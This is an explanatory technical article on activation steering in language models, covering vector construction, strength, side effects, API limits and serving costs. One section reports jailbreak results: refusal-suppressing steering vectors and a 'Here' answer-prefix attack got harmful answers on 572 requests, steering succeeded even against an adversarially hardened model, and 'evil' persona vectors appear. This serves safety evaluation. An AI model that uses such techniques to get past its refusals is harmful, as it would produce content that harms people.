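# The costs and limits of activation steering: model access, side effects and choice of strength

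## What does activation steering do inside a model?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without changing the prompt or the model's weights (the parameters learned in training). The operator adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. This shifts the output towards a chosen topic, tone or trait. Researchers have applied the method to refusals, false statements and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whatever the user says.

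In May 2024, the AI company Anthropic put a modified version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model online for about 24 hours under the name Golden Gate Claude. Its researchers had found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model processed a mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they strengthened it. They did not retrain the model or give it hidden instructions to talk about bridges. When users asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge in fog.

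The demonstration also showed the method's difficulties. Answers unrelated to San Francisco got worse. Simon Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* records a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that tells the cook to pour the chocolate over a bridge, and quotes the demo's own notice warning users not to expect "reasonable" responses. Users could talk to the altered model, but Anthropic noted at the time that its customers had no means of manipulating the model in this way themselves. The results also depended on the strength of the steering. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind the demo, holding the pattern at ten times its normal maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. At around a hundred times that maximum, steering typically reduced the model to nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

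### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to predict the next one. For each token the model starts with a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. An attention component in each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward component then processes the result for each token separately. In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, and leaving out the rescaling of each component's input, a layer computes

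h′ = h + ATTN(h)

h_next = h′ + FFN(h′)

Each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. This running vector h, one per token, is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream, multiplies it by a matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score, and turns the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

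Steering also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations. If so, moving the residual stream along a direction should make the corresponding concept more present in what the model computes next. The beginner's tutorial *Implementing activation steering* illustrates this with the sentence "I hate the world". Subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and adding the difference while the model processes the sentence, moves the internal state towards "I love the world". The hypothesis is unproven. Templeton and colleagues build on it, but they consider it quite plausible that some concepts occupy more complicated shapes than a single direction.

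### Adding the vector

The whole operation fits in one line:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the strength, which multiplies v before it is added to h. A negative α pushes h away from the target concept, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

Once added, the vector affects the model's output in two ways. It travels unchanged through the residual connections to the end of the network, where it directly raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others. It also enters the input of every later layer, which changes what those layers compute. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final state as h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the combined effect of those changes. R(α) has no simple form because it depends on all the remaining layers together, which is one reason a vector's effects are hard to predict from the vector alone.

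### Where the vector comes from

The simplest way to compute a steering vector, called difference of means, is to average the model's activations at one layer over texts that show the target concept, then subtract the average at the same layer over texts without it.

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers. Two texts with the concept give (1, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 0), so the positive mean is (2, 0, 1). Two texts without it give (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1), with a negative mean of (0, 0, 1). The steering vector is

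v = (2, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 0)

The second and third numbers vary from text to text, but their averages are the same in both groups, so they are zero in v. If the stream for a new prompt is (3, 1, 0), steering with α = 1.5 changes it to (3, 1, 0) + (3, 0, 0) = (6, 1, 0). In a real model, the other differences never cancel this completely, so v contains the concept along with whatever else differs between the two groups of texts.

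Early versions of activation steering used very little data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces this work back to Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 used optimisation to find vectors that made the small model GPT-2 reproduce chosen sentences. A year later, Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which needed no optimisation. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the method subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another and adds the difference at a single token position.

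In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) replaced the single pair with hundreds. Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. One question is about a proposal to change the model so that it speaks in more slang, and the two answers are to consent or refuse. Since the two versions differ only in the final letter, most of what the question contributes to the activations cancels in the subtraction, and averaging over many pairs reduces the remaining noise. The team tested the resulting sycophancy vector on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with a user who proposed eating nothing but dessert. The model called this a great idea at α = 2, but at α = −2 it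 declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat.

Golden Gate Claude got its vector from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to break activations into many parts of which only a few are active at once. Its first half turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activities, and its second half tries to rebuild x from them:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

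Each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is the activity of feature i on the current token, which is never negative, and b is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction error and total feature activity, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so they work out what each one represents by examining the texts on which it is most active. One of the 34 million was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

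Templeton and colleagues steer with a feature by clamping it, which means fixing its activity at a chosen value c on every token without changing the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. This amounts to adding (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ to the residual stream, so clamping is the steering formula with a strength that depends on the feature's activity at each token. Suppose a feature never exceeds 4 on ordinary text and the researchers clamp it to 40. The strength is then 36 on a token about the bridge, where the feature is already at 4, and 40 on a token about pretzels, where it is at 0. The researchers usually had to go beyond a feature's normal range to see anything interesting, and they suspect this is because related features normally fire together, whereas clamping moves only one of them.

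Whether SAE features or difference of means gives better steering vectors depends on how much data the comparison allows. Templeton and colleagues took seven concepts that they could steer with SAE features and built difference-of-means vectors for them from one or two examples each. Only two of the seven vectors worked about as well as the SAE features. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that difference of means outperformed SAE features in *AxBench*, a benchmark of 500 concepts on two of Google's open Gemma models, with 72 positive and 72 negative examples per concept. The models and the SAEs differed too, but the larger data set probably explains much of the reversal. Templeton and colleagues had expected that SAE features might lose their advantage with more examples.

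### Layer, position and strength

Once operators have a vector, they still have to choose the layer where they apply it and its strength. They usually choose the layer by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues did so with strengths of 1 and −1 and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. The vector from layer 13 also worked at other layers, even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information, so an edit comes too late.

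Methods differ more in which token positions they steer. CAA adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) likewise steers only the text that the model generates, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer all positions of the prompt. Anthropic's clamping applies at every position, including the user's question. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) lists this as one of the method's weaknesses because it may change how the model processes the question as well as how it answers.

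Values of α from different papers are not directly comparable. Some researchers scale v to length 1 first, while others keep its natural length. The length of the residual stream also varies, and Panickssery and colleagues report that it generally grows exponentially from layer to layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that the same α can therefore be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. It instead uses relative strength (written η here), which is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual stream, and tests values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In the three-number example, the added vector has length 3 and the stream has length √10, or about 3.2. If that stream length is typical for the layer, η is about 0.95, so the added vector is nearly as large as everything the model had computed up to that point.

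The formula has few parts, so a controlled experiment is easy to set up. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds a difference-of-means vector of length 1 at layer 40, at every token position, in a model that always outputs its most probable next token. Because token choice isn't random, any difference between two outputs comes from α, and a run at α = 0 is the control.

### How researchers score the effect

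A steered model has to show the target concept and still be usable. Most current studies give the first judgement, and part of the second, to another language model. In the scheme that Wu and colleagues introduced, a judge model reads each response and gives it 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

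overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is 0 if any of them is 0. A response with 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, where an ordinary average would give 1.67. One that repeats the name of the bridge forever gets full marks for the concept and 0 overall. The single number is convenient for ranking methods, but it hides what a gain in the concept has cost. *Steerable by Design* (2026) therefore keeps the concept score apart as the effect of steering and treats the other two as its price.

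AI judges also have weaknesses. Panickssery and colleagues, who had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate behaviours from 1 to 10, warn that its scores can shift with the wording of the judging prompt, although the scores agreed well with their own ratings on a sample they checked by hand. Fluency scores also cannot detect lost knowledge, because a model can write fluently and still be wrong. To check for lost knowledge, researchers run capability benchmarks with and without steering, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use the broadest set of tests, with 15 measures that include mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse. They define a side effect as the unsteered model's score minus the steered model's score on the same prompts. They ran the less resource-intensive tests on all 500 of their concepts and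 the more intensive ones on only 50.

Cross-entropy needs neither a judge nor test questions. It measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

cross-entropy = −(1/n) Σ log p(actual next token)

A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one tenth has a cross-entropy of 2.30. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, 2 and 10 in these cases, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect guessing among. Taimeskhanov and colleagues compute cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text, and their theory of steering strength predicts how it changes with the strength α. Cross-entropy detects general damage early but does not show which ability has been damaged.

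Activation steering has three limits. It requires white-box access, because the vector has to enter the residual stream and a public API accepts only text. It causes side effects, because the layers after the edit use the altered stream for everything they compute, including things unrelated to the target concept. It also works only within a range of strengths, which differs between models, layers and vectors and which operators still find largely by trial and error.

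## Why can't steering be applied through a public API?

To steer a model, the operator has to read its activations to build the vector and change them to apply it. The operator can build the vector in advance. A difference-of-means vector, for example, requires running the contrasting texts through the model once, and the operator can reuse the result for as long as the model stays the same. But the program running the model has to apply the vector during every forward pass, which is one trip through all the layers, by adding αv at the chosen layer before it continues. Each new token takes one pass, so a 300-token answer requires about 300 additions.

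Some versions of steering also require reading the model's activations during every forward pass. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) use steering to check models for bias. They move the residual stream to a neutral point along the steering direction before adding the vector, so they need to know its current position along that direction. Clamping an SAE feature also requires reading the current activations.

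Write access is harder to do without than read access, because someone who could only read activations could find a vector but not apply it. Someone with only write access could still try vectors blindly and keep the ones that changed the output as intended, though this would be slow with thousands of numbers to set.

### What the APIs expose

With a public API, the model runs on the provider's computers and the customer sends requests over the internet. Anthropic's *Create*, the reference page for its Messages API, describes a request as a list of messages containing text or images, for which the model generates the next message. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a similar exchange that also accepts audio and files. The model computes its activations from these inputs, none of which is itself an activation.

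OpenAI's API also has some settings that come closer to the model's computation. Customers can request log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token it produced, and change the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. They can also set a token bias, a number from −100 to 100 that the system adds to a chosen token's score before the model picks one. According to OpenAI, a bias between −1 and 1 makes a token somewhat less or more likely, while −100 or 100 should ban or force it.

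All these settings concern the token scores, which the model computes after its last layer. Log probabilities carry some information about the final state of the residual stream, but they are a poor substitute for reading a middle layer because many different middle states can lead to the same few probabilities.

OpenAI's newer models expose less than its older ones. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove both settings whenever a GPT-6 model is reasoning (working through a problem in extra tokens before it answers). Customers can't turn reasoning off in Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The general documentation still includes the token bias but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting.

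Two other OpenAI features do not give access to a model's internals, though they could be mistaken for it. The company's newer interface can return a model's reasoning tokens in encrypted form, so that the customer can send them back in a later request (OpenAI, *Create a model response*). Even unencrypted, these would be tokens and not activations. The other feature, "mid-turn steering", is OpenAI's name for sending the model further written instructions while it is still working.

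Fine-tuning does change the middle layers. The customer supplies examples of the desired behaviour, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them and runs it. In principle, a change to the weights could reproduce steering exactly, because adding αv at every position is equivalent to adding a constant to the layer's output. Anyone who holds the weights can build that constant in permanently, but a fine-tuning customer can't request this edit. The customer chooses only the examples, and the training procedure determines which weights change and by how much.

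OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, from May 2026 organisations that had never used the service could no longer start training jobs. In July the company extended the restriction to organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

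### How close a token bias can get

The token bias is the closest substitute for steering because it also adds fixed numbers to something the model has computed. In one special case the two are equivalent. Let h be the final state of the residual stream and W the matrix that turns it into token scores. If the operator adds the vector just before this multiplication, and the model's final rescaling is left out, the scores become

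W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The last term contains one number for each token in the vocabulary. It doesn't depend on h, so it is the same for every prompt and at every step. A customer who could set a bias on every token could enter these numbers and get exactly the same output as steering.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, "bridge", "toll" and "salt". The rows of W are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), the steering vector is (1, 0) and α is 3. In a conversation about San Francisco, the stream is (0, 1), which gives scores of 0, 1 and 2. Steering changes the stream to (3, 1) and the scores to 6, 4 and 2. In a recipe, the stream is (0, 4), and steering changes the scores from 0, 4 and 8 to 6, 7 and 8. Steering raises the scores by 6, 3 and 0 in both cases, so a bias of 6 on "bridge" and 3 on "toll" would have the same effect.

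Suppose the operator adds the vector one layer earlier, and the layer in between adds max(0, h₁ − h₂) to the second number. Without steering, this layer adds nothing for either text. With steering, the San Francisco stream becomes (3, 1), the layer adds 2 to the second number, and the scores are 6, 6 and 6. The recipe stream becomes (3, 4), the layer adds nothing, and the scores are 6, 7 and 8 as before.

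| Where the vector enters | Rise in scores, San Francisco | Rise in scores, recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Just before W | 6, 3, 0 | 6, 3, 0 |
| One layer earlier | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 3, 0 |

No fixed bias can produce both entries in the bottom row. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between tokens matter, and these are 1 point in one text and 3 in the other. A real model has dozens of layers after the edit, and their attention components also bring in altered information from earlier tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final state as h + αv + R(α). A fixed bias can imitate the contribution of αv but not that of R(α), which changes with the context.

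Even a vector added after the last layer is only approximately a fixed bias, because the model rescales the stream before multiplying it by W. If the rescaling shrinks the stream to length 1, for example, the steering vector adds about 1.9 points to "bridge" when the stream is (3, 1) and 1.2 points when it is (3, 4).

A customer could in theory request one token at a time and send a new bias with each request. But to choose each bias, they would need to know how steering would change the closed model's scores in that context, which only someone who can steer the model can compute. They could instead run an open model with and without steering and send the difference in its scores as the bias. This would work only if the API accepted a large bias on every request and the two models had matching vocabularies. It would also transfer only the change in the open model's next-token scores, leaving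 the closed model's own layers unsteered.

### Why no prompt produces the steered state

A prompt, unlike a token bias, affects the middle layers, since every activation depends on the text. But in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that under fairly general conditions, with probability 1, no prompt produces the same activations as steering. "Non-surjective" in the title means that some activations can't be produced by any prompt.

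The intuition that prompts can't reproduce steering comes from counting. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, although enormous. Each prompt gives one point in activation space for every token position. These points take up no volume in that continuous space, and no prompt reaches the states between them. Steering moves one of these points by αv. If v were random, the probability of landing exactly on another point would be zero.

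But operators compute v from the same model rather than choosing it at random, so it could line up with the points. This happens when the contrast set has just one positive prompt s′ and one negative prompt s. Then v = h(s′) − h(s), and adding v to the activation for s gives exactly the activation for s′. The theorem on difference-of-means vectors therefore requires at least two prompts on each side.

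Mishra and colleagues prove it by treating the model's weights as the variable. For a given steered prompt s and another prompt s′, they define

g(Θ) = ‖h(s′; Θ) − (h̃(s; Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

where Θ stands for all the weights, h(s′; Θ) is the ordinary activation for s′, and h̃(s; Θ) is the activation for s just before the model adds the steering vector at the current position. The strength is 1. The function g is zero only when the ordinary and steered states coincide. It is also real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. This holds because the model consists of smooth operations, and a difference of means is only a sum of the model's activations.

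A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. If g is above zero for one choice of weights, it is therefore above zero for almost all choices. The team constructs such weights by hand. In one case they set nearly everything to zero, so that the network only passes on information about each token's position, and check that the two states differ. The random weights a model has before training therefore make the states coincide with probability zero. For trained models, the paper relies on an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that a finite number of training steps doesn't make the activations of different prompts coincide.

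An operator could still choose a vector that reproduces another prompt's activation at one position. Mishra and colleagues prove that the two runs then almost surely diverge at the next token, so a prompt that imitated steering throughout an answer would need a coincidence of probability zero at every step.

The theorem requires smooth activation functions, such as GELU and tanh, which excludes functions with a kink, such as ReLU. It also requires training to start from random weights. The contrast prompts must vary in length, and no position may hold the same token in every positive prompt, or in every negative one. Contrast sets often fail this requirement as worded, because chat models put the same marker at the start of every prompt. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless believe all practical contrast sets meet it. The proof seems to need much less variety, so the problem is probably the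 wording.

Numerical precision is a more serious gap in the proof. The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them in a limited number of bits. Suppose a model has 2,048 numbers per token at 16 bits each and a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens. The stream at one position can then take at most 2^32,768 different values, but there are about 2^34,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens. Some prompts must therefore share exactly the same value, which almost never happens with exact numbers. This means the proof no longer rules out a prompt that reaches a steered state, though it doesn't show that such a prompt exists. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover reduced precision.

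The theorem also covers only exact equality. It applies at any nonzero strength, even one too small to change the output. A prompt that came very close to the steered state would be just as useful as one that reached it, so the measured distances matter more in practice than the proof.

### How far away the prompts are

Mishra and colleagues measured these distances in three small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to about a billion parameters. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. They searched for a matching prompt with SipIt, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one gives the right activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position.

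SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. The team then made it accept the nearest token at each position, however far away it was. In most cases this reproduced the original prompt word for word, and the model answered it as it would without steering. Raising the steering strength didn't bring the activations closer to those of any other prompt. Results were similar for a version of the Llama model stored at only 4 bits per number, which makes the precision gap less worrying.

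The algorithm only considers prompts of the same length as the original, so the team also tried longer ones. They put up to 64 harmful questions with compliant answers before the test question. With 32 or more of these examples, the Llama model began to answer questions it otherwise refused, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In another test, the team showed the model a steered answer and asked it to copy the text. The model copied it verbatim, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

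No search of this kind can cover all prompts, and ten prompts per vector is a small sample. But the copying test shows that two runs can produce the same words from different internal states. So although the theorem shows that no prompt recreates the steered state, a prompt may still produce the behaviour that steering causes. A caption in the paper states that no real prompt exhibits the steered model's behaviour, which the proof does not establish.

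The paper's jailbreak results show how close a method that needs no access to activations can get to the behaviour steering produces. The team made several models begin their answers with the word "Here" and compared this with steering on 572 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the usual refusal phrases, which is a generous measure because evasive or useless answers also count.

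| Model | No attack | "Here" as first word | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

For the ordinary Llama model, controlling one word works nearly as well as controlling the activations. The last row shows a version of the same model whose developers trained it to resist disturbances to its internal states. That version blocked the "Here" attack completely, but steering still succeeded in nine cases out of ten. So steering a model into harmful answers is weak evidence that an API customer could get those answers with text. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of vulnerability separately in safety tests.

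The same gap raises a problem for researchers who steer models to study them. Cyberey and colleagues tested models on simulated court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They removed explicit signs of gender or race from the text and instead changed how the model represented gender or race internally. They often found substantial bias where changing the text had shown little. If steered states never occur in normal use, some of this bias might not occur either. The team anticipated a version of this objection and ran a second text-based test with different wording changes, which revealed bias that the first had missed. Researchers need a check like this whenever they use steering results to describe a model that people will use only through text.

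### Why a vector from another model doesn't help

Customers of a closed model can easily get a steering vector for an open one, but it probably wouldn't work in the closed model even if the provider agreed to add it. Cyberey and colleagues call steering vectors "model-dependent". Models differ in the size of the residual stream and in what its entries represent.

A steering vector made for one model may not fit another. Each model's residual stream has a fixed number of entries, and a vector with 2,048 entries can't be added to a stream with 4,096. The layers don't correspond either, since there is no agreed way to match layer 13 of a 32-layer model to a layer in an 80-layer model.

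Even between models of the same size, the entries mean different things. Take any model and rotate its residual stream with a matrix Q, so that h becomes Qh everywhere. Then adjust the weights to match. A component that used to compute Mh now uses the matrix MQᵀ, and since QᵀQ is the identity, it gets the same result:

(MQᵀ)(Qh) = Mh

If the model's rescaling steps depend only on the length of the stream vector, the new model gives the same answer as the old one to every prompt, but its steering vectors are different. If Q swaps the first two entries, the vector (2, 0) for some concept becomes (0, 2), and adding the original (2, 0) pushes the new model towards whatever its first entry now represents. There is no reason to expect two models trained from different random starting points to use the same coordinates, even if they behave alike.

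A researcher with access to both models can try to translate a steering vector v from one to the other. They run the same texts through both models, record the pairs of activations, and find the matrix T that best predicts the second model's activations from the first's. Tv is then a candidate steering vector for the second model. This method works only to the extent that the two models represent the concept similarly, and it requires activations from the second model, which an API doesn't provide.

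The strength also needs adjusting between models. Mishra and colleagues used the same published procedure to build a separate "evil" vector for each of their three models. They set the strength to 2 for the Qwen model, as that procedure prescribes, but this setting produced garbage in the Llama and Gemma models, so they lowered it to 1 for both. The contrasting texts can be reused across models. Anyone with white-box access to another model can run the texts through it and compute a new vector in that model's own coordinates.

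## Who can steer a model, and what does it take?

A provider faces no technical barrier to accepting a steering vector along with a prompt. It already runs every forward pass, so it could add the vector itself without revealing the weights. Anthropic tried a limited version of this in 2024, and several services now do it for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Steering as a service

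Anthropic's trial, the Beta Steering API, let selected developers adjust a subset of Claude's internal features. In the sign-up form, Anthropic described the technology as still in the research phase and allowed its use only in experiments, not in products. Anthropic could monitor testers' requests and withdraw access at any time. It is unclear what became of the trial. The form gives no end date, and the company's current Messages API does not accept features or vectors.

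In December 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire launched Ember, an API for steering two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, with SAE features. Finding the right features in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B is hard, so Ember included an Auto Steer mode that suggested features and strengths from a short prompt. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* now carries a February 2026 notice that the company has deprecated its SAE demo interface and API, with no reason given.

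Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, still offers hosted steering of open models. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, users can search for a feature by its description or upload a vector, and the site shows the normal and steered answers side by side. The site can add the vector to the activations, multiply the part of the activations that already lies along it, or cap how far they go in that direction. Programs can send up to 240 steering requests an hour.

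The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research computing project backed by the US National Science Foundation, gives much broader access. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models whose internals researchers can read and change remotely. With a free access key, they write the change in Python using the NNsight library, and NDIF runs that code inside the forward pass of a model it has already loaded.

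NDIF calls this design "structured access" because users can probe and customise a model without getting a copy of its weights. NDIF's code example replaces one component of a one-trillion-parameter model, saves some of its attention values and requests gradients. NDIF hosts open models, but a company could run the same kind of service for a closed one.

Providers have said little about why they restrict steering. Anthropic told applicants that it could not admit everyone, and its terms forbade using steering to cause harm or bypass Claude's ethical training. Before launching Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour to prevent misuse. Safety researchers could apply for access to these features. The filters had limited effect, because anyone with suitable hardware could still download Llama and steer it without them.

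The concern about misuse is reasonable, because steering got harmful answers even from the hardened Llama model that blocked Mishra and colleagues' text attack. Providers may also fear that activations would help competitors copy a model, though neither company gives this as a reason.

### What steering costs on open weights

When a model's weights are open, the main expense is running it. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes, too much to fit on ten 80-gigabyte GPUs. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 3 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. The 2026 abstract *NDIF* says that most studies of model internals use small models because of computing limits.

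A steering vector takes almost no memory to store and almost no computation to add. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per token, adding a vector at every layer takes about 43,000 additions per token, compared with the roughly 3 billion operations needed to produce the token. But the operator also has to interrupt the program that runs the model, usually by installing a hook, a piece of code that the program calls at a set point in the forward pass. This can slow inference servers, which gain much of their speed from running each pass without interruptions.

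In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured the slowdown. They built steering into vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, and ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on a single A6000 GPU. The table shows tokens per second for answers of up to 2,048 tokens.

| Steering | One request at a time | Many requests in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 58.6 (−14%) | 7,244 (−4%) |
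| All 28 layers | 56.8 (−16%) | 7,074 (−6%) |
| Three vectors, all layers | 52.3 (−23%) | 6,854 (−9%) |

Steering 28 layers instead of one requires 28 times as many additions but reduces speed by only two or three more percentage points. Most of the slowdown therefore seems to come from interrupting the model, not from the additions themselves. If so, the percentage slowdown should be smaller for larger models, which take longer to run each layer, though Xu and colleagues did not test one. They describe the overhead as modest throughout, which is fair for batches, but three vectors cut the speed by about a third for single requests with answers of up to 128 tokens.

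The team used vectors of zeros for these measurements so that steering would not change the length of the answers. A real vector can make answers longer or shorter, which could easily affect the bill more than the hook does.

EasySteer produced about 22 times as many tokens per second as repeng, an older steering library, when both generated long answers in batches. With one request at a time, it was only 1.6 times as fast, so most of the advantage comes from vLLM's ability to handle many requests at once. Researchers who steer with older tools don't get this benefit.

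Batches create a further difficulty when users want different vectors. Goodfire, for instance, suggested serving ten groups of customers with different levels of conciseness and technical detail by adjusting features for each user. A server processes many users together by stacking their residual streams as the rows of one matrix. If everyone gets the same vector, the hook adds αv to every row. Otherwise it has to compute

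hᵢ ← hᵢ + αᵤvᵤ

where u is the user whose token occupies row i. The rows change constantly, since new requests join the batch as soon as others finish. EasySteer handles this by attaching a steering configuration to each request and giving the hook information about every token. Its three-vector test applied all three vectors at every position, so the table doesn't show what it costs to serve a different vector to each user.

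Building the vector takes a contrast set, usually of between a hundred and a thousand texts, and a search over layers and strengths, which takes longer than processing the texts. Trying 28 layers and ten strengths on 100 prompts produces 28,000 answers. At 300 tokens each, EasySteer running in batches would generate them in about 20 minutes on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A judge model then has to score them, which may well take more compute than generating them. Xu and colleagues supply ready-made vectors for eight areas of application, and operators can skip some of this work if one of them fits their model.

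### Writing the steering into the weights

Operators can avoid the hook by changing the model's weights instead. Suppose a matrix W in some layer turns its input z into a contribution Wz to the residual stream. Changing W by ΔW shifts that contribution by ΔWz, so every such edit is also a shift in activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that weight edits and activation shifts are equivalent to first order, meaning for small changes.

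To steer along a direction d of length 1, the operator can replace W with

W′ = W + a·ddᵀW

The edited matrix's contribution is W′z = Wz + a(dᵀWz)d. Here dᵀWz is the component of the original contribution along d, so the edit steers along d with strength α = a(dᵀWz). Setting a = −1 removes this component, and setting a = 1 doubles it. The edited matrix is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed.

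GPT-6 Astra used this formula in an experiment that became widely known in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, better at mathematics without gradient-based training. Qwen tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra changed about 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

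Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, recovered Astra's edit by comparing the edited model with the original. Astra had changed the output weights of 64 neurons in each of layers 15 and 19, with a = −6, so the neurons now write five times as much as before along the direction, with the opposite sign. Their original output along the direction is larger when the model is looping, so the edit steers most strongly when the model needs it most. In layer 15, that output averages 0.098 in looping texts and 0.063 in texts that finish, which gives steering strengths of about −0.59 and −0.38 respectively.

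Takehi and colleagues present the result as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argue that Astra instead acted like a clever researcher using known steering techniques. It wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, used them to build a direction that isolates looping, and chose which layers to apply it to. The synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers. Wang and colleagues also improved on the edit by training a second vector that sets the steering strength. The algebra supports their description of the edit, but it can't show how much Astra learned from reading the weights.

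Unlike adding a fixed vector, this kind of edit scales something the matrix already writes. If a matrix writes (3, 1) and d is (1, 0), the edit with a = 1 changes this to (6, 1). If the matrix writes (0, 1), the edit changes nothing, whereas adding (3, 0) would give (3, 1). Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, point out that amplification therefore can't produce a feature that isn't already present. They also say that a constant vector "cannot be absorbed into weights". This is true of the matrices, because a matrix always maps an input of zeros to an output of zeros. But some models also have bias terms, constants added after the multiplication, and these can hold αv directly.

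Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms in these layers, but Syed found that training can imitate them by changing the weights on inputs that hardly vary from token to token. One such input in layer 2 has a mean of −2.688 and a standard deviation of only 0.067. Changing its column of weights in W by (−0.1, 0) adds about (0.27, 0) to the stream at every position, give or take 0.007. When Syed trained only four such columns, the model stopped looping on most problems. He then left the weights unchanged and added three fixed vectors with hooks. The vectors matched the accuracy of the edited weights on 96 problems (45.8% correct compared with 42.7%, and 11.5% for the original model), although fewer of the answers finished.

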